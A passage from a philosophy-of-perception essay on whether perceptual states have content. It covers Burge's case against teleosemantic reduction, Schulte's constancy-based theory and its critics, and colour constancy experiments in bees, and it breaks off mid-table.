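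Human vision is a harder case for Hutto and Myin. They argue that predictive coding needs no content. On this theory, the brain continually predicts its own sensory signals and corrects itself when the predictions fail. Rescorla largely agrees, because the brain could be comparing one pattern of neural firing with another. But he points out that many Bayesian models include no claims about predictive coding, and that their priors concern speeds, sizes and directions of light in the environment. Hutto and Myin do not explain how to describe a prior for slow speeds without mentioning speeds. Unless they can, without content we lose the explanation of why low contrast makes things look slower and not faster.

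### Seeing in order to act

Springle makes a different objection to the Bayesian defence. Bayesian models of vision usually assume that the function of vision is to represent the world accurately, so their success cannot show that this is its function. Its function might instead be to guide action. Engineers who use an approach to computer vision called Active Vision build systems for particular tasks. One such system turns a surveillance camera to follow a moving person without identifying what it is following. Biological vision may contain many systems like this.

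Springle also draws on the philosopher Kathleen Akins, who argued in 1996 that the sense of temperature exaggerates some changes in temperature and plays down others, according to what matters to the body. Akins called such senses "narcissistic". Accuracy might help an animal act well, but an inaccurate response can sometimes help it more, so a system that evolved to guide action did not necessarily evolve to be accurate.

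Burge answers that constancies show which systems have the function of representing. Springle doubts this because constancy is incomplete, and follows the philosopher Gary Hatfield in suggesting that visual space shrinks with distance. Hatfield points out that if size constancy were complete, the walls of a long corridor would not seem to converge. He thinks that when people can identify the real size of a distant object, they do so by judgement.

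Carl Granrud's research on children gives this some support. He found that, beyond about 3 m, apparent size diminishes with distance for both adults and children. When he asked for an object's real size, adults gave much better answers, but children did so only if they could reason about the effects of distance, an ability that develops between the ages of five and ten. Granrud concluded that size constancy at long range comes from thinking, not perception.

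These results weaken the case for treating long-range size constancy as perceptual, but they bear less on constancy at close range or on lightness constancy. The corridor is also a doubtful example, because its walls can look parallel even though they converge in the visual field, just as a distant adult takes up less of the visual field than a near one without looking shorter. Hatfield would dispute that description, which is one reason experiments on apparent size have not settled the matter.

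Springle proposes to replace accuracy conditions with conditions of appropriateness. A percept would be more like an instruction than a description, and it would succeed if carrying out the instruction met the perceiver's need. A hungry monkey's percept of a branch might be an instruction to reach, which is appropriate if reaching would get the monkey food.

This view keeps a standard of success, which Hutto and Myin's account lacks, and it suits a frog snapping at a fly, but it fits laboratory measurements less well. In Holway and Boring's experiment, for example, setting the adjustable disc larger or smaller would not have met any need of the observer's. The same percept of size can also guide reaching, stepping, throwing and drawing, each with its own standard of appropriateness. When errors in these activities correlate, psychologists can explain this by a single estimate of size that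 is too large or too small by a certain amount. They would lose that common explanation if they gave up accuracy conditions.

### Perception as a relation

Relationalists reject content for reasons that have little to do with models. According to Schellenberg's *In Defense of Perceptual Content*, the strictest relationalists hold that perception is a relation between a perceiver and things in the environment, and does not represent them. Many relationalists are also disjunctivists, who hold that a genuine perception and an illusion differ in kind even when the perceiver cannot tell them apart. Burge argues that disjunctivism conflicts with vision science. Vision scientists assume that, barring malfunction, the same proximal stimulation in the same perceiver leads to the same kind of percept. An oasis and a mirage that produce the same pattern of light on the perceiver's retina should therefore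 lead to the same kind of percept.

Goldhaber (2019), in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, replies that psychologists and disjunctivists classify percepts for different purposes. Psychologists group the oasis and the mirage together because the visual system produces both percepts in the same way. A philosopher interested in knowledge can separate them because only the percept of the oasis puts the traveller in a position to know that water is there. Both classifications could be correct. Goldhaber defends disjunctivism about knowledge, which need not deny that percepts have content. A relationalist who does deny it still has to say what the two cases share, or else give a separate explanation for each of how stimulation leads to what the traveller seems to see.

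### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan keeps inner representations but gives their content a smaller role. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she argues that representations are real causes of behaviour, and that assigning contents to them is a "gloss", an interpretation that people add because it is useful. In her precis of the book, she denies that any special relation links a mental state to what it is about, and holds that the same state could have had a different content or none.

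On Egan's view, the theory proper in vision science specifies the mathematical function that a mechanism computes. Suppose the mechanism multiplies every measured speed by 0.5 when contrast is low. The arithmetic would be the same if the input came from something other than moving patterns. For Egan, calling the input a speed helps psychologists connect the arithmetic with their original question of why faint patterns look slow. She reads Bayesian models the same way. Rescorla reports that she denies they are committed to any inner states between input and output, and that she takes no side on whether to interpret them realistically. He replies that the models plainly do describe such states, including priors.

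Rescorla also objects that the mathematical description depends on arbitrary units, so it cannot be what is psychologically real. Egan replies that this is like saying an adding device must use base 10. She has a point, since multiplying by 0.5 gives the same proportional result in metres and in feet, and a theorist could identify the function by whatever stays the same when the units change. But this would not distinguish a mechanism for speed from a mechanism for size that does the same arithmetic. Egan could distinguish them by adding facts about what normally causes the mechanism's inputs and what its outputs control. Rescorla would answer that psychologists identify the mechanism by what it represents, and that no one has shown how to restate their theories without doing so.

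So Egan doesn't need accuracy conditions to explain how the visual system gets from its input to its output. But without the gloss she could not explain an illusion as an illusion, because nothing in the arithmetic makes an output of 5 a mistake about something moving at 10. She does not regard this as a loss to the theory itself, but Burge would regard it as a loss to the science, since he thinks illusions are among the main things vision science has to explain.

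If Egan is right, constancy could still affect when the gloss is useful. A state that tracks a plate's roundness as the plate projects many different ellipses is easier to describe by mentioning the plate than by listing the ellipses. But such a state would then differ from sensory registration in how convenient it is to describe this way, whereas Burge needs the two to be different kinds of state.

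The book has not ended the dispute. Orlandi's (2026) review, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes Egan's position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism, which treats representations as useful fictions. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, question whether realism about the inner states fits with a pragmatic view of their contents. One reason for concern is that neuroscientists often find a state by looking for activity that varies with something in the environment. To find the brain's prior about light, for example, they would look for activity that changes with the assumed light direction. If what the activity is about is only a matter of convenience, whether it counts as one state may be too.

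Radical enactivists object that Egan doesn't go far enough. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if content is only a convenient label, we lose the main reason for positing mental representations, and that some forms of cognition have no content at all.

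## Burge's case against reducing representation to biological function

Many philosophers accept that perceptual states have content and try to explain that content by causes and biological functions. If they succeed, representation begins wherever the right sort of function first appears, which may be in systems far too simple to have perceptual constancy. Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* that such explanations fail.

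### Indication, function and use

On an informational theory, a state represents whatever it indicates. Dretske's definition of indication, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, is strict. A state R indicates a condition C only if C obtains and, given suitable background conditions,

P(C | R) = 1

Like the Megalosaurus fossil, such a state can carry information but not misinformation. Theories based on causes instead of probabilities have a similar problem. Suppose a small fox makes Joan believe that there is a cat in the garden. If her belief represents whatever causes it, its content is "a cat or a small fox", so her belief is true.

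Teleosemantics uses biological functions to explain how representations can be wrong. On the usual account, a trait's function is what earlier instances of it did that led natural selection to favour it. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it secretes none. In Dretske's later theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

Millikan and the philosopher David Papineau look instead at how an animal uses the state. Papineau explains in *Teleosemantics* (2016) that if a system responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the purpose of B is to achieve E, then R represents the condition C in which B would achieve E. For example, vervet monkeys look up when they hear one of their alarm calls. Looking up helps them survive if an eagle is coming, so the call means "eagle", even if clouds and aeroplanes often set it off. The same reasoning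 applies inside a single animal, where the visual system produces a state and the motor system uses it.

Dretske's best-known example shows how little these theories require for representation. Some marine bacteria cannot live in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which align with the earth's magnetic field and so steer them down to oxygen-free sediment. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die. Dretske saw that whether this is misrepresentation depends on what the magnetosomes have the function of indicating. They misrepresent if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, since they still align with that field near the magnet. A theory based on use favours the first reading, because swimming along the field helps the bacteria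 only if it takes them to the sediment, but a bacterium represents something on either reading.

In 1986, Dretske tried to raise the threshold for representation by requiring that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. This requirement excludes the bacterium, but it also seems to exclude any sense that works from birth without learning. He later appears to have dropped it as a general condition.

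In *Burge on representation and biological function*, Vicente finds three arguments in Burge's book against theories that reduce representation to biological function: that nothing motivates them, that accuracy and fitness do not match, and that they blur the distinction between registration and perception.

### Is there anything to explain?

Philosophers who want to reduce representation to something simpler usually find it puzzling that a physical arrangement of brain cells could be about an eagle. Burge denies there is a puzzle, since he thinks the success of vision science is reason enough to accept representation. In *A Teleosemantic Response to Burge's Attack on Semantic Reductionism*, De Souza Filho (2024) calls this position "primitivist naturalism", the view that representational states are part of nature but cannot be reduced to anything more fundamental.

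Vicente replies that a reductionist need not find representation mysterious. How far the sciences form a unity is an open question, and one way to investigate it is to test whether the properties one science studies are identical to those another studies. De Sá Pereira (2023), in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, adds that explaining representation is different from eliminating it. Physicists can take time as basic in their own work, and others can still reasonably ask what time is.

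Burge allows that sciences sometimes reduce one thing to another, as when chemists identified water with H₂O, but he thinks such proposals should come from scientists. That is good advice about where to look for reductions, but it does not show that a philosopher's proposal is false. De Souza Filho also concludes that Burge has not shown reduction to be unmotivated. At most, the argument from motivation shows that psychologists can carry on without a reduction, which does not count against any particular version of teleosemantics.

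### Accuracy and fitness

Burge's second argument is that there is a "root mismatch" between representational error and biological failure. Biological functions concern contributions to survival and reproduction, whereas accuracy is a relation between a state and the world and has no practical value in itself. Burge therefore holds that a predator detector's function is to start the behaviour that avoids predators, not to detect them.

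Some arithmetic shows how far accuracy and fitness can diverge. Suppose a small animal hears 1,000 rustles in the grass, and a predator causes 10 of them, or 1%. Fleeing needlessly costs 1 unit of fitness, staying when there is a predator costs 500, and the other outcomes cost nothing. The average cost per rustle is then

always flee: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
always stay: 0.01 × 500 = 5

Fleeing is the better policy whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 501, or about 0.2%. At a chance of 1 in 100, an animal that always flees is therefore better off than one that always stays, even though 99% of its alarms are false. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why bodily defences that do little harm, such as coughing and vomiting, so often occur when there is no danger.

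The table adds two animals that flee from only some rustles. A response counts as correct if the animal flees from a predator or ignores a harmless rustle.

| Animal | Needless flights | Predators missed | Correct responses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always flees | 990 | 0 | 1.0% | 990 |
| Selective, misses some predators | 99 | 2 | 89.9% | 1,099 |
| Never flees | 0 | 10 | 99.0% | 5,000 |
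| Selective, misses none | 99 | 0 | 90.1% | 99 |

Burge is right that accuracy and fitness are different quantities. In the first three rows, the more often the animal is correct, the worse it does. The two selective animals are correct almost equally often, but one loses 11 times as much as the other.

The alarm may still have the function of indicating predators. Papineau points out that false alarms are wasted effort, however common they are. All the benefit of fleeing comes from the ten occasions when there is a predator. Similarly, fertilising eggs is the function of sperm, even though nearly all sperm die without doing so. Nesse also notes that better information allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety, as in the last row of the table, so selection can favour a more accurate detector when such information is available.

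Burge avoids this reply in his own example by making the false alarms useful. He imagines an animal whose needless sprints make it stronger and more agile, and so better at escaping real predators. When it flees from nothing, he says, it misrepresents its surroundings, but no biological function fails.

Graham, in *The Function of Perception*, answers that a trait can have several functions, as the tongue does in eating and talking. The alarm may succeed in exercising the animal and fail in detecting a predator. The example is also less general than it looks, because without the benefit of exercise a false alarm would be a biological failure. And being physically fit is little help if the detector puts the predator in the wrong place, since the animal may run straight towards it.

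Papineau deals with useful false beliefs in a similar way. Suppose an inflated view of their own popularity encourages people to be enterprising, and such beliefs evolved for that reason. He says the beliefs then have two functions, raising morale and guiding action, and only the second determines their content. For example, someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 because they think they are popular will get the money only if the belief is true. Papineau still needs a reason to prefer the second function, and that reason cannot assume what the beliefs are about. One possible reason is that beliefs in general guide action, whereas few raise morale.

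Graham also attacks the principle behind the example. As he reconstructs the argument, Burge assumes that an effect can be a biological function only if it furthers fitness in itself. Few effects meet that standard. A polar bear's white fur helps it eat because matching the snow hides it from its prey, but matching a background is no more useful in itself than accuracy or pumping a liquid. By this standard, the heart would not have the function of pumping blood, and biologists could attribute few functions to any organ beyond feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing. Biologists instead look for whatever explains how a trait contributes to those activities. Accuracy often explains this, as it would for an animal picking its way along a cliff.

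The objection succeeds against the claim that accuracy cannot be a biological function, but Graham does not think it establishes teleosemantics. He imagines a species that has become immobile, feeds like a plant and no longer uses its accurate percepts for anything. When one of these creatures misperceives something, no biological function fails. A teleosemanticist could say that the creatures' perceptual states have lost their content along with their function, just as an emu's wings no longer have the function of flight. Burge would say that the creatures still perceive as long as psychologists need accuracy to explain their constancies. In addition, a state must have accuracy conditions before it can have the function of being accurate, so that function cannot be what gives the state its accuracy conditions.

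Vicente's reply avoids this difficulty because it starts from Dretske's idea of indication, which does not presuppose content. Suppose a state in an animal's brain tends to occur when something nearby changes suddenly. At first the state has no function. It then becomes linked to fleeing, and animals with the link survive more often, so the link spreads. According to Vicente, this single selection process gives the state two functions, to cause flight and to indicate sudden changes. The state can perform either one while failing at the other. In Burge's example, it causes flight as it should but fails to indicate what it should. This kind of theory therefore predicts the cases Burge offers as counterexamples.

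Burge could object to the second function. Vicente himself contrasts the state with a chameleon's skin, which selection favoured because it matched its surroundings. Matching is something the skin does, but being caused by sudden changes is not something the brain state does. Vicente concedes that biologists' usual definition of function, which mentions only selected effects, may need revising. The revision is reasonable, because the link to fleeing would not have helped if the state had occurred at random. He suggests that anyone who doubts that the state originally occurred in response to the right thing could adopt Millikan's theory, on which the state's content depends on what its users needed.

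Vicente also applies the mismatch argument to Burge's own account of registration. Like a percept, a registrational state can fail to indicate what it should while its effects happen to be useful. Yet Burge says that registrational states have the function of correlating with features of the environment. If correlating can be a biological function in registration despite this mismatch with fitness, the mismatch cannot show that it isn't a biological function in perception. Burge can reply that accuracy is more than correlation, but that reply relies on his distinction between perception and registration, not on the mismatch. Vicente grants that Burge's arguments are much more convincing together than individually.

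The mismatch argument refutes the cruder theory that a state is accurate whenever it happens to benefit the animal, but not Papineau's theory or the version of Dretske's that Vicente defends. On both of these, a state has a specific function that it fails to fulfill when it is in error, even if the error is lucky or useful. De Souza Filho also concludes that Burge has not found a flaw in the central thesis of teleosemantics.

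De Sá Pereira offers another counterexample, a tiger stalking a deer. The tiger must track the deer's size, colour and position as the distance and light change. Only about one hunt in five succeeds, but none would if the tiger could not perceive the deer accurately. This example does not count against Burge's view. As the review of *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out, Burge accepts that accurate perception often helps animals survive, but he denies that accuracy and usefulness are the same thing.

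### Registration and perception

Burge's third argument is that if having the function of carrying information were enough for representation, a bacterium's response to a magnetic field and a tiger's view of a deer would be representations in the same sense. The distinction between registration and perception would then disappear.

Vicente replies first that the difference between percepts and registrational states may be one of degree, even if it is an important one. His second reply is that it may be a difference in kind between two sorts of biological state. Formation principles produce percepts and not registrational states, but natural selection could still explain the functions of both, as it does for legs and wings, which are different kinds of limb.

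Teleosemantics can also distinguish between what simple and complex animals represent. Papineau discusses the kimu, creatures invented by the philosopher Paul Pietroski. Kimu are attracted to red things, so they climb hills at dawn to see the sunrise, and this happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valleys. If their response to red does nothing else, Papineau is willing to say that it represents the absence of predators. If the same visual system also helped them find apples and avoid blood, its state could represent red. On his theory, what an animal represents depends partly on how many uses it has for its states. But both kinds of kimu represent something, so this difference in content does not answer Burge's objection that teleosemantics sets the threshold for representation too low.

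De Sá Pereira accepts that objection. Dretske compared such cases to a speedometer, which represents a car's speed by registering the rotation of its axle. On this comparison, the bacterium could represent oxygen-free sediment by registering the magnetic field. De Sá Pereira finds this unconvincing because there is a simpler explanation, that the bacterium just reacts to the field. He proposes that complex animals have states with two indicator functions. The first, which bacteria share, is to indicate proximal stimulation. The second is to track distal causes, and only states with this function represent. But he describes the second function in terms of objectification, so his proposal is a reduction only if objectification can be explained without mentioning representation.

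The blurring argument therefore still counts against unrestricted versions of teleosemantics, whether they appeal to what a state has the function of indicating or to what its users need. But it depends on Burge's earlier claim that accuracy adds nothing to an explanation of registration, and a teleosemanticist who rejects that claim can accept that bacteria represent. Even if Burge is right, the argument shows only that some functions are not enough for representation. It leaves open a theory on which a state represents if it has the right function and a constancy mechanism produces it. Such a theory would keep Burge's threshold and still explain representation in biological terms.

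## Teleosemantic theories that use constancy to fix content

Peter Schulte has developed a theory of this kind. In *Perceptual representations*, Schulte (2015) answers Burge's complaint that teleosemantics attributes representation too widely by combining some of Burge's ideas with a theory based on how sensory systems produce their states. He later also used constancy to explain why a perceptual state represents an outside object rather than the retinal pattern that object causes. Philosophers call this the distality problem, and their usual example is a toad looking at a worm.

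### The toad and the worm

Common toads hunt small things that move lengthwise, as worms do. Ewert, Borchers and von Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, compared how often 20 toads turned towards moving black stripes with how strongly six classes of cell in the visual pathway responded to similar stripes. For stripes moving lengthwise, the responses of every class correlated with the toads' behaviour at about 0.9. For stripes moving side-on, which toads tend to ignore, only the responses of a class of midbrain cells called T5(2) correlated as strongly, while the correlations for the other classes ranged from 0.2 to 0.8.

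A worm activates T5(2) cells only by reflecting light that forms a certain pattern on the retina, so the cells respond to the pattern as well as the worm. It is natural to say that their activity represents prey, but statistics alone would favour the pattern. Suppose a worm produces its typical pattern nine times in ten, the pattern activates the cells nine times in ten, and nothing else activates them. The probability of activity is then 0.9 given the pattern but only 0.81 given a worm. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that theories that assign content by the strongest statistical link pick out causes too close to the animal.

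Appealing to biological function does not immediately settle whether a toad's visual system represents worms or retinal patterns. Selection favoured toads that responded to worms, and they did this by responding to worm-like retinal patterns, so their visual systems have the function of doing both.

A separate question is which property of the worm the cells represent. The philosopher Karen Neander says they represent something small and elongated that moves along its own length. They would respond to a strip of cardboard moving this way but not to food of the wrong shape. Her answer assumes that the cells represent something outside the toad, which a solution to the distality problem has to explain.

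Millikan's theory offers a quick solution. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a frog's prey-catching system does its job only if there is food in front of the frog, since light and retinal images can't feed it. The system's state therefore represents food. This solution doesn't require constancy, so it leaves the threshold of representation at the level Burge criticized as too low. It also fits poorly with mainstream vision science, in which the visual system represents the surface features of things before it represents hidden properties such as being nutritious.

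### Real size and retinal size

David Ingle reported in 1968, and again with J. Cook in 1977, that frogs select prey by its real size. Ewert and colleagues accept that toads do this too. Two weeks after metamorphosis, midwife toads judge prey mainly by visual angle, but about six months later they can judge its real size.

Judging real size requires information about distance, and one source of it is how far below the horizontal the prey appears. For prey on level ground,

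distance = eye height / tan φ

where φ is the angle between the horizontal and the line from the eye to the prey. If a frog's eyes are 3 cm above the ground, an insect 10 cm away lies 16.7° below the horizontal. Raising the eyes to 6 cm increases the angle to 31°. A frog that still took its eyes to be at 3 cm would put the insect only 5 cm away. *Frogs use retinal elevation as a cue to distance* describes an experiment of this kind. When the researchers raised frogs' eyes above the ground, the frogs snapped short of their prey, as though they assumed an eye height of about 3 cm.

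This is useful evidence for Burge, since Neander had conceded that researchers rarely describe a frog's neural responses as errors. Here the researchers do refer to the frog's estimate of distance. The frog may have registered the image correctly, and the natural explanation of its short snap is that it misjudged where the insect was.

The evidence about T5(2) cells is less clear than philosophers' use of them suggests. Ewert and colleagues found that the cells' activity in paralysed toads depended on visual angle, not real size. The researchers had no quantitative data on how the toad's brain converts visual angle into real size. The cells may behave differently in a toad that is free to move, or the conversion may take place elsewhere. The toad behaves as if it has size constancy, but these recordings do not show that size constancy produces the state philosophers have chosen as their example.

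### Dretske's several routes

Dretske's 1986 solution begins with animals that can detect the same thing in more than one way. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* gives the example of a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, either of which produces the same internal state, R. R cannot be about the sight or the sound in particular, because the other also produces it, which seems to leave the snake as the only candidate.

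Another candidate for what R represents is "a snake-like sight or a snake-like sound", since one of these is also present whenever R is working properly. To rule this out, Dretske required the animal to be able to learn new ways of detecting snakes. If the rat comes to associate a certain smell with rattlesnakes, the smell will produce R too, and later something else might. Because the list of stimuli has no fixed end, R represents the snake throughout the rat's life, not any finite list of stimuli.

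### Neander's asymmetry and the red insects

Neander wanted a solution that also covered senses that work from birth, which Dretske's learning requirement seems to exclude. She proposes that the toad's visual system responds to retinal patterns as a means of responding to prey, and not the other way round. If selection favoured a system for responding to two causes of a state, and for responding to the first as a means of responding to the second, the state represents the second. Garson describes the asymmetry in terms of information, saying that the retinal pattern carries information about the worm but not vice versa.

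Schulte tested this with an imaginary case. Suppose that certain insects turn red when they eat potassium, and that toads evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red, because toads need potassium. The causal chain is

potassium → red surface → light → retinal pattern → brain state

The imaginary toad responds to red as a means of responding to potassium, so by Neander's rule its brain state represents the insect as rich in potassium. Yet Neander holds that perception represents surface features, such as colour and shape. Ordinary prey does not raise this difficulty, because being nutritious does not cause a worm to be long and thin. In the imaginary case, the potassium helps cause the red colour, so her rule selects the potassium when, on her own view, it should select the colour.

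Neander could accept that these toads see potassium-richness, but this would undermine her reason for preferring her theory to Millikan's, which is that hers fits the way vision scientists explain perception. Schulte also thinks Neander's rule gives the wrong contents in some actual cases, including some in smell.

### Schulte's three conditions

Schulte keeps Neander's starting point, that a perceptual state represents what the system has the function of responding to when it produces that state. In place of her asymmetry, he adds three conditions:

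1. A constancy mechanism produces the state.
2. Among the causes that are normally present when the system produces the state, the state represents the most natural, which for Schulte means the least disjunctive.
3. If several causes are equally natural, the state represents the most immediate of them.

Balthazar's main example, quoted in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, is that an elongated object 1 cm high normally activates a toad's T5(2) cells whether its image is 2° or 32° high. By the formula for visual angle, these images correspond to distances of about 29 cm and 1.7 cm. An object of the right size is present on all such occasions, though the retinal pattern varies.

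The second condition, naturalness, deals with the same difficulty that led Dretske to require learning. "A 2° image with signs of a distant object, or a 32° image with signs of a near one, or …" describes something present every time, but it is a long disjunction, whereas "an object 1 cm high" is not. The third condition, immediacy, deals with the red insects. Redness and potassium-richness are equally natural, but redness is the nearer cause, so the toad sees a red thing. Naturalness has to come before immediacy, because otherwise the theory would pick out something on the retina or even further inside the toad.

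Schulte's theory also depends on history in a way that Burge's does not. Balthazar imagines a species whose visual system is capable of colour constancy but whose ancestors always lived under the same light. Each colour then always produced the same stimulation, so a proximal cause was present on every occasion that mattered to selection, and the capacity for constancy was never used. Schulte's theory would give such animals no determinately distal content unless he amended it, whereas Burge's criterion is the capacity itself.

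### Garson's objections

Garson raises three objections. The first is that the constancy condition is a restricted version of Dretske's idea. If a mechanism produces the same state in response to many kinds of stimulus, that is a reason to think the state represents their common cause rather than the stimuli, and constancy mechanisms are only one kind of mechanism that does this. Standard constancies each involve one sense, while Dretske's idea also covers states that several senses can produce. According to Garson, Schulte's argument supports the general idea but not the restriction. Schulte can say that he set out to explain only perceptual states, but Garson replies that a theory that covers more cases is better, other things being equal.

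Garson is right that the restriction does nothing to make content distal, but it does help keep the threshold from falling too low. Nicholas Shea's theory of representation, for example, requires among other things that a system produce the same outcome in response to a range of inputs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes meets this requirement to a minimal degree. The plant would still have to meet Shea's other requirements, but it shows how easily a system can respond to two inputs in the same way. Dretske excludes such cases by requiring learning. Schulte wants to include senses that do not learn, so he needs some other restriction, and Burge's is an obvious one to try.

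Garson's second objection is that the naturalness condition is ad hoc, because Schulte adds it only to remove unwanted disjunctions. Dretske, by contrast, observes that some animals can learn new triggers and that no finite disjunction is available for them. Garson's objection is somewhat unfair to Schulte, since philosophers such as David Lewis had already used naturalness to choose between rival interpretations of language and thought. Garson's own version of Dretske's solution is also incomplete. He says that the rat's system has the function of producing R in response to whatever stimuli its learning mechanism recruits. This still describes the function in terms of stimuli, not snakes, so he needs a further step to show that R represents snakes.

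The third objection is that the red insect case does not raise the distality problem. Everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect, and they disagree only about which property it attributes to the insect. Garson recommends keeping Neander's general theory and using Dretske's solution for distality. He may be right about how to classify the problem, but a complete theory would still have to determine whether the state represents redness or potassium, so Schulte needs his third condition or something like it.

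Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, replies that these criticisms miss their target and that the Dretskean alternative has two fundamental problems, which he calls the empirical problem and the problem of changing response functions. A difficulty of the first kind is that animals probably cannot learn new triggers for all of their perceptual states, particularly those early in visual processing. A difficulty of the second kind arises if learning a new trigger gives a system a new function, since R might then represent two stimuli this month and three the next, without ever representing the snake. Garson would answer that the function stays the same, but his answer relies on the description of the function that left out the snake.

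### The brightest region

Balthazar disputes a claim that Garson does not challenge, that only the distal property is always present when a constancy is at work. He uses the rule that the brightest surface looks white, a simplified form of the anchoring rule for lightness. The example scene has only two surfaces, A with a reflectance of 1 and B with a reflectance of 0.5. The table gives illumination and luminance in arbitrary units.

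| Lighting | Illumination on A and B | Luminance of A and B | Surface that looks white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A |
| Even, half as strong | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A |
| Uneven | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | B |

In the first two rows, A looks white although its luminance halves, which is lightness constancy. But A's region of the image is the brightest in both rows, so something about the stimulation also stays the same. In the third row, the brightest region is not a white surface, but it still looks white. Whenever this visual system correctly sees white, both a white surface and the brightest region are present, so the system seems to have the function of responding to both.

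Balthazar argues that this problem is general. A constancy mechanism has access only to proximal stimulation, so it must use some feature of the stimulation that stays the same when the distal property does. In another example, a frog sees a 1 cm insect whose visual angle is 5.7° at 10 cm and 2.9° at 20 cm, while its angle below the horizontal falls from 16.7° to 8.5°. At both distances, the visual angle is about a third of the angle below the horizontal. The frog could identify insects of this size by that ratio, which is a property of the stimulation, much like Gibson's horizon ratio.

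Schulte could argue that whiteness is a more natural property than being the brightest part of an image. Balthazar replies that being the brightest region is relational but not obviously disjunctive, and that some relations, such as distance, are perfectly natural. He adds that the physical basis of colour is also relational. In many materials, an electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's present energy level and a vacant higher one, and the rest of the light escapes.

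Reflectance itself may not be a better candidate, even though it is a single disposition of the surface. Surfaces can have the same reflectance for very different reasons, including the energy levels of their electrons, the vibration of their molecules and the size of tiny structures that make light waves interfere. Some philosophers regard properties with such varied bases as disjunctive. If neither cause is clearly more natural, Schulte's third condition favours the more immediate one, which is the brightest region.

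The objection is most damaging to constancies that use one cue. Human vision uses many cues to size and can still judge size when some are missing. The patterns of stimulation that lead to the same percept may then have little in common except that a thing of that size normally causes them, and a list of them would be disjunctive in the way Schulte needs. Balthazar expects realistic mechanisms to rely in the same way on more complex features of the stimulation, but the more complex the feature, the less plausible it is that the feature is as natural as size. The objection is still awkward for Schulte, because a simple constancy could leave content undecided between the distal and the proximal.

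He could avoid this by bringing back Neander's asymmetry. The visual system responds to white surfaces by responding to the brightest region, and not the other way round. The asymmetry would exclude proximal causes. Among the distal causes, redness rather than potassium would then be the content because it is more immediate. But constancy would then no longer make content distal.

### A threshold without irreducibility

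A theory like Schulte's can use constancy without assuming representation, whereas Burge's definition of constancy assumes it. Researchers can identify a brain state by its pattern of neural activity and test whether it stays the same when an object's image changes but its size does not. Because this test can be described without referring to accuracy, function and constancy can then be used to explain accuracy conditions. Treating constancy as the threshold of representation therefore does not require Burge's claim that representation is irreducible.

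The two thresholds might differ slightly, because Burge distinguishes constancy from mere tolerance without giving a formula. If a constancy is just a mechanism that keeps one state correlated with one distal property while stimulation varies greatly, then the fruit-fly larvae that follow both strong and weak odours may well have one. Schulte's later attempt to build a general account of constancy from standard examples is therefore essential to his theory.

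Schulte also needs a reason to think that a state without constancy represents nothing. The distality problem provides part of one, because without constancy there may be nothing that makes the state about the worm rather than the retinal pattern. But the state could still represent the retinal pattern. To rule that out, Schulte could define perceptual representation as being about the outside world, which would settle the matter by stipulation, or he could borrow Burge's argument that accuracy adds nothing to explanations of mere registration. A teleosemanticist can use that argument because it doesn't depend on Burge's opposition to reduction.

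Burge also faces a version of the distality problem. Altschul (2015) examines the closely related disjunction problem for Burge's theory, which allows percepts of the same type to be accurate in one context and inaccurate in another. Burge answers the distality problem by appealing to activities, such as eating and mating, that animals engaged in before they represented anything. This is close to Millikan's point that retinal images do not feed frogs. Burge uses these activities to explain which things percepts are about, but denies that they explain what it is to represent. It is hard to see why a fact about biological function could explain the first but contribute nothing to explaining the second.

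## Perceptual constancy in insects and other invertebrates

Burge places the simplest perceivers among the arthropods. In *Origins of Perception*, he adds that bees and birds tend to have colour constancy, while many mammals seem to lack it. To test such claims, researchers train an animal to pick something out by its colour or size, then change the stimulation while keeping that property the same. An animal without constancy can still pass the test if its receptors merely adapt to the new conditions, or if it responds to some feature of the stimulation that did not change.

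### Colour in bees and butterflies

Many animals respond to wavelength without having colour constancy. The water flea *Daphnia* swims towards green light, a sign of algae, and avoids ultraviolet light near the surface. *Toward a Mechanistic Understanding of Color Vision in Insects* describes such responses as hard-wired and highly dependent on intensity, whereas an animal with true colour vision can tell colours apart whatever their intensity. About a century ago, Karl von Frisch showed that honeybees can do this. He trained them to land on a colour, and they could find it among shades of grey, including one of the same brightness.

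Some hawkmoths can discriminate colours by starlight. According to *Colour vision in nocturnal insects*, each receptor then catches only 1 to 16 photons from the brighter targets during the period over which it sums light, so the moth's visual system must pool signals across receptors or over time. But telling colours apart under one light does not show colour constancy, which requires recognising a colour when the light changes.

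In 1981, Christa Neumeyer trained honeybees to choose one colour from several similar ones and then tinted the lighting. The bees mostly kept to the trained colour, though their choices shifted slightly. In 1988, Annette Werner, Randolf Menzel and Christian Wehrhahn ran a stricter test. They trained bees to visit one patch in a display of many colours, then changed the lighting so that a different patch reflected the same light as the trained patch had during training. The bees still chose the trained patch.

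A simplified example, which leaves out the bee's ultraviolet receptors, shows what this control excludes. Suppose two patches both reflect 60% of green light, but the trained patch reflects 40% of blue light and the other reflects 80%. The lamps give 100 units each of blue and green light during training, and the experimenter then halves the blue.

| Patch and lighting | Blue light sent | Green light sent | Blue signal if receptors adapt |
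|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patch, training light | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Trained patch, test light | 20 | 60 | 40 |
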